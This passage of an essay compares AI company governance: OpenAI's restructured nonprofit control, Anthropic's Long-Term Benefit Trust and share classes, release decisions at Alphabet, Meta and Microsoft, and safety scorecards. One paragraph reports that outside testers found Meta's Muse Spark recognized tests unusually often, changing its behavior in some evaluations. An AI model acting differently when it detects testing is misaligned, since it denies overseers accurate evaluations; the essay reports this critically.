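OpenAI has repeatedly reworded its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the word "safely" disappeared when the company restructured. The OpenAI Foundation now says the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The *Report Card* overstates the legal effect of deleting "safely" by treating it as the removal of safety from the mission. The mission that binds OpenAI is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring agreements did not change. The agreements themselves mention safety throughout, and Jennings's office described the mission in October 2025 as including safe development. The word "safely" was also a later addition, since the goal in OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, which Lévesque quotes, was to benefit humanity as a whole.

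The mission's wording still matters in practice because OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission when they decide on safety, while directors at an ordinary company can ignore a vague mission statement. A mission that does not mention safety makes it easier for OpenAI's directors to argue that humanity needs a quick release.

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles it wrote as a nonprofit, is more specific. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it therefore does not legally bind the company.

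### The first annual report

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the natural reading is that the first report was due by late October 2026.

OpenAI had published none by early September, according to Not For Private Gain, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The agreement sets no deadline, so the company could argue that it has until the end of the year. Even so, this is among the easiest of its obligations to meet and for an outsider to check.

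Even a report might not answer the important questions. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim points out that the PBC's own board decides how to weigh competing interests and what to disclose. The coalition has asked OpenAI to explain when the SSC has used its authority, how many people work for it and how management informs it of incidents, but the agreement doesn't require any of these details.

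### Stronger than planned, weaker than before

OpenAI and the attorneys general present the deal as giving the Foundation real control. OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, describes the Foundation as in charge of a business with the same mission. Jennings said she had secured "primacy for safety and security", and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) quotes Bonta as saying that the concessions ensure "safety will be prioritized". All three had just negotiated the deal and so had a reason to praise it. Bartlett, a legal scholar without that incentive, is quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). He found the arrangement unusual and saw a "pretty active role" for the SSC, but he called the overlap between the boards a big question.

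The coalition judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a loss compared with the 2019 structure. Both judgments are right, and much of the disagreement comes from which baseline people choose. The *Report Card* is harsher, arguing that a board with so much overlap was never likely to put the mission ahead of profit.

The critics' strongest evidence concerns the Foundation's capacity to use its powers. Its rights to appoint directors, demand staff and halt releases are substantial, and OpenAI has met the formal terms that outsiders can verify, with the apparent exception of the annual report. But the documents cannot ensure that most directors want to use those rights against the business they also run. OpenAI is therefore a poor example of a weak legal structure when compared with other companies. If it breaks its safety commitments, the more likely cause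 is who holds the powers and how well informed they are.

### After a stock-market listing

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, AP (2026) reported. Selling shares to the public would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation's Class N shares carry the power to appoint directors. However, the Foundation's board could give up those shares, and new investors might press it to do so. It would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakened the shares. The agreement gives him time to examine such a change and lets him take a dispute to court, but it does not give him a veto.

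New shares would also dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that OpenAI's March 2026 funding round may already have cut that stake to about 22%. The smaller the stake, the fewer of the other shareholders would have to agree to remove a director. At 22%, the holders of about 86% of the shares not owned by the Foundation could remove one.

Public stockholders could sue more easily than private ones. But OpenAI's charter, unlike an ordinary PBC's, requires directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests when deciding whether to halt a release, which would make a suit over that decision harder. Investors who dislike this rule can pay less for the shares or ask for it to be changed before they buy.

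A stock market listing might make the Foundation's powers easier to judge, because companies that go public in the United States normally have to file their charters and most important contracts. If regulators treat the contract covering the SSC's approval right as one of those contracts, investors and the public will be able to read what the committee can refuse.

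## What Anthropic's charter and prospectus allow its Trust to do

Anthropic's Trust chooses most of the company's directors, but it cannot order the company to do anything. If the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to break a safety commitment, they can ask for information, give advice and, if that fails, replace four of the seven directors. Since the stock-market listing of November 2026, the trustees have shared control with Anthropic's seven co-founders, who together hold a narrow majority of the votes on most other matters.

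### The 2023 design

For three years, most of what outsiders knew about the Trust came from the lawyers who helped design it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman) explains that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful before laws restrained the companies building it, and believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. They therefore wanted a structure that committed the company to its mission without driving investors away.

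Anthropic created Class T stock at the close of a 2023 funding round and gave it to the Trust. The stock would let the Trust elect one of the board's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. A critic who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that one trigger for an increase was raising a total of $6 billion.

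Anthropic picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who wanted to delay a profitable model could lose the seat if the others disagreed.

The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. These rights are valuable because they are the Trust's only independent source of information about what happens inside the company, but trustees still have to know what to request.

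The Trust has the same purpose as the company. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic pursue profit together with its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors they elect have the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they may therefore accept a weaker safeguard partly for the sake of stockholders' returns, and the trustees could support them in good conscience.

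### Empty seats

The Trust filled its seats on the board slowly. It elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. By November 2024 the company had already raised $13.7 billion, more than twice the $6 billion in the charter. The Trust later added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Anthropic announced that the Trust had also appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

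Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left the board with three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees had given up their majority and let the chief executive, whom they were meant to oversee, cast the deciding vote.

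The Trust has also had trouble keeping its members. Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, still serves. Paul Christiano, another of the five, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

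Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rules on financial independence. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock, but they can apparently take a senior job at the company as soon as they leave the Trust. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Nothing suggests that this motivated Cuéllar. A ban on later employment would make it harder to recruit trustees who understand the company.

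Anthropic (2026) announced in July that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined the Trust. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, followed in October, which left one of the five seats vacant. The fourth trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads a national security think tank. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards the Trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds fit that description, since none of the four built a career in AI safety research. They may still be able to tell whether Anthropic ran a test it had promised, but they would need help to judge whether the test was any good.

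### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes before listing. The table draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, and on Lichtenberg's (2026) account of the original filing, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. "General votes" are votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including elections for the three board seats that the Trust does not fill.

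| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
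| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no general votes | None |

The Class F share keeps the founders in control no matter how many shares Anthropic issues or the founders give away. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity and could give up as much as 98% and still have a say in how the founders vote. If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The Class F share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so five would have to leave.

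Unlike the trustees, the founders have a financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each would keep about $4 billion in stock even after the promised donations. The founders may care more about the mission than about this money, but the structure relies on their doing so.

Class N stock carries no general votes, which limits the formal power of the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and computing. At the listing, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of this stock to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. These companies can still put pressure on Anthropic through their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A delayed release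 could make such a target harder to meet, despite Class N's lack of votes and the Trust's independence.

### Three disputes between the Trust and the founders

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The answer depends on the issue in dispute.

The Trust has the advantage in a dispute over directors because it elects four of the seven, a majority of a full board. If one of those four voted to release a model before the company had finished the tests it promised, the trustees could replace that director without the founders' consent. They cannot replace the other three, whose seats the founders control with their 50.1%. But the board appoints the chief executive, so the Trust could elect directors willing to dismiss Dario Amodei from that job, although the founders could keep him on the board.

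The trustees would still need the directors to agree with them, since directors owe their duties to the company and are not obliged to vote as the trustees wish. Replacing several directors at once would be drastic, and employees might object as fiercely as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

The founders and the Trust's directors can normally block each other's charter amendments. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it, so the Trust's four directors could stop a proposal at the board and the founders could defeat it in the stockholder vote. For example, the founders could not delete the public benefit from the charter if the Trust's directors opposed them, and the Trust would need the founders' agreement to add a rule that put safety ahead of profit.

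A dispute over a model release is the one the Trust is least likely to win in time. Stockholders do not vote on releases, so management can go ahead unless the board stops it. The trustees would have to learn of the problem, then persuade at least four directors to intervene or find replacements who would. By then the model might already be in use. The advance notice the trustees receive may not cover a release. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares. Customers use Anthropic's ordinary products through its servers and never receive a copy of the model, so a launch might not count as a transfer.

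The Trust could still change who makes the next decision, so it is better suited to correcting a pattern of broken commitments over several months than to preventing a single breach.

The board's safety and risk committee could shorten the delay. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, lists the committee's members in October as Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold Trust seats. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience with a regulator that can keep a product off the market. But the report doesn't mention any power for the committee to halt a release by itself. If the committee lacks that power, its two members would need at least two more votes on a full board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act without asking the other directors.

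### Checks on the trustees

Listed companies normally have a committee of independent directors that selects candidates for the board. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", where one holder or group controls the election of directors, and the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. The Trust's power, which is meant to keep the board independent of management, has thus allowed an executive to help choose board candidates. Her position does not give her a vote on the Trust's four seats, but the committee could influence whom the trustees consider by advising on candidates.

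The Trust might also have agreed to limit its choices. The charter in force before the listing referred to a voting agreement that the Trust appeared to have signed, as loops noticed. Until the agreement's terms are known, outsiders cannot rule out that it restricts whom the trustees may elect.

Employees provide another check through their Class E stock. It has no financial value, and Rijo reports that they lose it if they join a rival. It lets them vote only on limited matters, and the most important of these is probably the Trust itself, since Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. That would mean neither group can do so alone.

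Giving employees this role has advantages for safety, because they are more likely than public investors to know whether Anthropic kept a promise, and the founders would have to convince them that the trustees were wrong. But most employees of a fast-growing technology company also own ordinary stock, so a long delay could cost them money, and they work for the founders. Their vote would be a real obstacle only if they trusted the Trust more than management.

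The original design provided three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, so that option should no longer be available. A supermajority of stockholders could use the "kill switch" to make changes without the trustees' consent. The lawyers wrote that the required supermajority would increase over time, as people gained experience with the Trust and Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

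The earlier charter contained the voting thresholds for changing the Trust, according to the critic who obtained it. By October 2026, according to loops, the charter no longer had a provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement.

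Anthropic has also planned for the loss of either controlling share. Once Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a common defence against hostile takeovers. If someone uncommitted to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That is a weak substitute for the Trust, because the new holder could elect four directors who interpreted those provisions loosely.

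### Was the Trust ever powerless?

The best-known early criticism, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. It added that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. After reading the charter, the same critic wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that these concerns "all still stand in some form", but was mildly reassured to find nothing worse.

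Morley and colleagues had defended the override as a deliberate safeguard. They argued that stockholders needed protection against trustees who used their powers badly, because nobody had tried such a trust before. They called the arrangement a modest experiment. As Anthropic's outside counsel, they had a professional interest in defending their own work, but the risk of trustees misusing their powers was real.

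The prospectus supports the lawyers on one important point, that the Trust is not powerless, because it can elect and remove a majority of directors. The critics' main fear, that large investors would unite against the Trust, is now much less plausible, because those investors combined cannot outvote the founders.

But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and their employees now control the override, so the listing has made the Trust safer from investors but not from management. The lawyers' description of the override as protection for stockholders no longer fits, because the people who can use it include the executives the Trust is supposed to check.

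The Trust should therefore be most useful when investors press Anthropic to break a commitment that the founders want to keep, because the trustees and founders would together control all seven board seats. The Trust offers less protection if the founders want to break the commitment and most employees support them. While the founders remain, their beliefs could also explain a good safety record. The Trust's effect on safety may be clearer after enough founders leave, when, in Mowshowitz's reading, the Trust will run the company.

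### What remains private

Days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the Trust as opaque and able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The prospectus gives the Trust no general veto, so it would have to block decisions mainly through the directors it elects. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed on October 26, so the trust agreement is apparently now public and the complaint about secrecy is partly out of date.

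Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding. The Trust has no duty to publish filings, according to loops, so outsiders do not know how often the trustees ask for information, whether management refuses, or what advice the trustees give. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the trustees approved of a change to a safety commitment, objected and lost, or never discussed it.

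The detailed accounts of the Trust by Kahn, loops and Reuters don't mention it ever overruling management. Its known actions are appointments. This is only weak evidence that the trustees are passive, since a private warning might have persuaded executives to change their plans without the public finding out. Still, nobody can yet credit the Trust with enforcing a particular commitment.

The trustees have a public place to object, because Anthropic (2026) gave them the closing commentary in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* and intends to publish the report every year. The listing should also make their strongest action, replacing a director, more visible. American securities rules require a listed company to promptly report a director's departure, so if the Trust replaced one over a broken safety commitment, the public would at least learn that the director had gone.

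## Who decides on safety inside Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and they answer to a chief executive and an ordinary board. None of the three has a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The companies differ in how much of the chain of command outsiders can see and in who controls the shareholder votes.

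| Parent | Who approves a release | Who is above them | Who controls the parent's votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, then Sundar Pichai, the chief executive | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chairman | Zuckerberg |
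| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Satya Nadella, chief executive and chairman | No single holder or group |

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sought outside control over their technology before OpenAI existed. In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843 that 9to5Google summarised. The agreement kept Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper, this went further than the OpenAI Foundation's present powers, since the Foundation lost its special role over AGI in 2025. But the board's control would have begun only once somebody declared a system to be AGI, and it would not have covered a model that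 fell short of AGI but could help somebody make a biological weapon.

DeepMind's managers later negotiated for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Singh (2021), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. The Verge reported that a different ethics board, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work, and that senior Google executives held most of its seats. DeepMind responded that it still had "operational autonomy".

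A parent company can withdraw the autonomy it has granted a lab. In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined lab. The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* quotes Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai's expectation that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress". DeepMind had previously asked for distance from Google's business, but after the merger it built the models for Google's products.

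Google DeepMind is an unusually useful comparison because its founders, like Anthropic's, worried enough about AI to seek limits on their company's owners. Anthropic's founders designed a trust to limit their investors, but Google DeepMind's founders did not get the structure they wanted. If Google DeepMind keeps its promises about as well as Anthropic does, the founders' beliefs probably matter more than legal form. If it does worse, that supports the view that legal form matters, although Google's size and many products could also explain the difference.

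### Google's launch forum and its councils

The Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board and advises on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. The Council does not approve releases, but having directors on it is useful because they could take a warning straight to the full board.

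Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific about who decides. When a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The governance section is three sentences long and names no person or committee. One outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes most of the April 2026 update but calls this section thin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise concludes that it is still unclear which body at Google could halt a release independently of the executives.

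Those executives changed in August 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, took over daily operations. He also oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, so he is responsible both for finishing Gemini and for the unit whose forum decides whether it is safe. If he and Pichai both wanted to release a model, only Alphabet's board could overrule them, and Page and Brin have enough votes to choose that board.

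The framework also gives the reviewers considerable room for judgment. They may take into account what competitors have already released. If a rival's public model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This makes sense for a single release, because an attacker could use the other model. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. This discretion also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Google has followed its framework, because it could release a dangerous model and still comply.

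### The pledge against weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company published AI Principles that listed weapons among the uses of AI it would not pursue. Google removed that list in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

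Google openly withdrew the pledge rather than breaching it. Alphabet's legal form was the same in 2025 as in 2018, so form alone cannot explain why Google kept the pledge for seven years and then dropped it. Legal form does help explain why the pledge was so easy to remove, because management needed no consent from a charity, trustees or an attorney general. But a body charged with protecting the company's mission might not have made much difference. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also retreated from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

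Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to restore some limits from inside the company. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a campaign he began in early 2026 over Google's cloud contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and later extended to a planned military deal. In his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he sent a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but that it made no further progress. Management insisted that Google would not sign the military deal, but Google later signed it. By Turner's account, its restrictions were weaker than those OpenAI had obtained.

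Turner is a disappointed campaigner, and Google's managers would presumably tell the story differently, but his account is useful because it describes what happened to an objection. He could reach the head of the lab, but there was nobody he could appeal to whose job was to defend the old promise. An OpenAI employee could at least take a safety complaint to a committee with the power to act on it, though it might not treat a military contract as a safety matter.

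### One officer and one shareholder at Meta

Meta is more open than Google about who makes safety decisions. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for the whole process of testing models and adding safeguards. A Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments. The two first rate the model's risk without safeguards, and that rating determines the protections Meta must add. They then review the remaining risk and can demand more tests or safeguards, or approve the release.

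The framework is inconsistent about who must approve a release. One passage lets either officer do it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Either way, the Director is in a weak position, because the Chief AI Officer is the Director's boss and decides how much staff and computing power the Director gets, though the framework requires these to be sufficient. Zuckerberg created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, whom he had hired to lead the lab that builds Meta's models, so he gave the final say on safety to the executive with the most to gain from a launch.

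Employees who think Meta has violated the framework can report it confidentially. The reports go to internal governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. Of the three, only the governance staff took no part in the approval decision, so a complaint that a model was wrongly approved depends heavily on them. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the framework gives it no specific role in releases.

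Zuckerberg ranks above all of these people. His special shares carry ten votes each and give him about 60% of Meta's votes, though he owns well under a fifth of its stock. He can overrule the Chief AI Officer and replace directors who object. He could also hold back a profitable model for a year, and no investor could remove him for it. Anthropic's founders protected themselves from investors in a similar way. Meta is therefore a test of whether freedom from investors is enough to make a company keep its promises, or whether it helps only when the person who has it cares about safety.

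The process affected Muse Spark, a model that Meta released in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the model would help someone carry out an attack. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added monitoring for persistent misuse. It then rated the risk "moderate or lower" and released the model, as the framework prescribes.

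Outsiders had little opportunity to check that judgment beforehand. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on April 8, introduced the revised framework and presented the company's safety work on Muse Spark. The detailed report is dated April 28. It discloses that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model the group had examined before. Meta investigated and found an effect on the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. The disclosure is candid, but Meta alone decided that the finding was no reason to delay the launch.

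### Microsoft and the safety board it shared

Even Microsoft's largest shareholders, fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, hold far less than half of its shares. If enough investors agreed, they could replace Nadella and the whole board. They might punish either a reckless release that damaged the company's reputation or a long delay.

Under its safety framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft tests its most capable models for help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. To recommend releasing a model, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for AI governance make the final decision or delegate it. Microsoft also promises to pause development and release if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. This is a strong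 promise, but everyone who decides whether a risk has been sufficiently reduced works for Microsoft.

Microsoft once had a safety board that it did not fully control. It set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021 with OpenAI, whose most advanced models it was putting into its own products. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. They used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

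Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, after OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation described in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* had reported in 2023 that Microsoft was already testing its chatbot publicly in November 2022, with problems similar to those that embarrassed the company after the official launch. Microsoft denied in 2024 that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then told The New York Times that some users had received results from an early version before the board's review.

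The test bypassed an internal procedure but apparently did not breach a public promise, since the White House commitments were still eight months away. Even so, it shows a weakness in the board's design, because Microsoft ran Bing and could start the test without the board's approval. OpenAI could object, but it was poorly placed to enforce the rule because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

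In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, THE Journal reported. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It covers how models should behave and leaves release decisions with the same executives. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the company will follow it.

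### What a large parent can afford

A large parent company has money, lawyers and specialists that a start-up would have to build up from nothing. Google's red team for harmful content, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company. Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of its product teams would test high-risk systems before release. A separate department can make such a promise meaningful, because its staff do not miss their own targets when a launch is delayed. But all of these figures and descriptions come from the companies themselves, and they measure effort, not whether the companies kept their commitments.

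Legal exposure also grows with the size of the parent, at least in Europe. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. Alphabet took in about $400 billion in 2025, so if regulators counted the whole group, the maximum would be around $12 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Alphabet and would hurt only a much smaller company. So the argument that big companies have more to lose depends on how the law sets its penalties.

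Google provides the best evidence that a parent company can support an AI lab through a delay. In August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, according to Nolan, and Google had lost several of its leading researchers. A start-up that missed such a date might have had to face its investors with nothing to sell. Google DeepMind's money comes from a parent with enormous advertising revenue, so it does not face the same form of threat as the company in Weiss's example, whose investor will cut off funding unless it drops a safeguard. The delay shows that Alphabet had the money to wait for a safeguard, but nothing suggests that Google delayed the model for safety reasons, so it is unclear whether Alphabet would choose to wait for one.

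### Deadlines and reorganisations

A parent company that funds a product also sets its schedule, and Bing is the clearest case. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023 despite a warning from OpenAI that it was not ready, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. The chatbot gave wrong or strange answers in long conversations, and within about a week Microsoft limited users to five questions per chat and 50 per day.

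OpenAI, which was under nonprofit control, was more cautious than Microsoft, a listed company, though both knew the technology well. This fits the theory that legal form matters, but their commercial interests also differed. Microsoft stood to win search users from Google, while OpenAI had its own chatbot and would have gained less from an early launch of Bing's chatbot. The companies might have disagreed in the same way if both had been ordinary corporations.

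A parent company can also change who its safety teams report to whenever it wants. Google's *Building for our AI future* (2024) announced that the company was moving its Responsible AI research teams into DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. Two years later, Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles its lobbying, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, could not take away its safety committee's powers without dealing with two attorneys general.

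Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research. According to Nolan, Dean explained that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in a company's financial interest. Dean knows Alphabet from the inside, but he was also promoting a new company. Discovery Loop is also not fully separate from Alphabet, which is a founding investor and will supply its computing power. This gives Alphabet the same kind of leverage that Microsoft had over OpenAI.

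## Scorecards that compare companies

Researchers have published three large scorecards since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest overall scores in each. These results appear to support the idea that a mission-protecting body makes a company keep its promises, but the scorecards measure different things. Only one systematically compares what companies did with what they had promised, and Google is almost level with the two leaders on that one.

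### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, including nine that joined after July 2023. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

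OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The average was 16, and Apple came last with four. OpenAI's two-indicator lead over Google is small given how often the scorers first disagreed.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only companies whose tests covered every risk listed in the commitments. However, only Google and Inflection met the indicator for giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

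This study comes closest to measuring adherence, because it judges companies against their own promises. But it measures only the adherence that companies chose to disclose. Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had published about themselves and treated silence as failure, although just one of the eight commitments requires a company to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but some of them may have had good security and sensible reasons not to describe it.

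The scoring was also lenient in that a company got credit for an adequate step even if it did something contrary elsewhere. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The wording of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers work with SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%.

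Governance makes up a quarter of the score and covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the board oversees. Anthropic got 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, Amazon 21%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi whose framework SaferAI had helped write, got 38%, more than OpenAI. A company can apparently get a good governance score by taking expert advice on what to write down, so these scores are weaker evidence that structure matters than they first appear.

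These percentages measure the quality of companies' promises, so a company could score well and still break every promise, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without reporting its test results, although the company's framework had promised to share them.

They also had to leave out the clearest breaches, because six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Inflection, never published the frameworks they had promised and so had nothing to grade.

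### The Future of Life Institute's index

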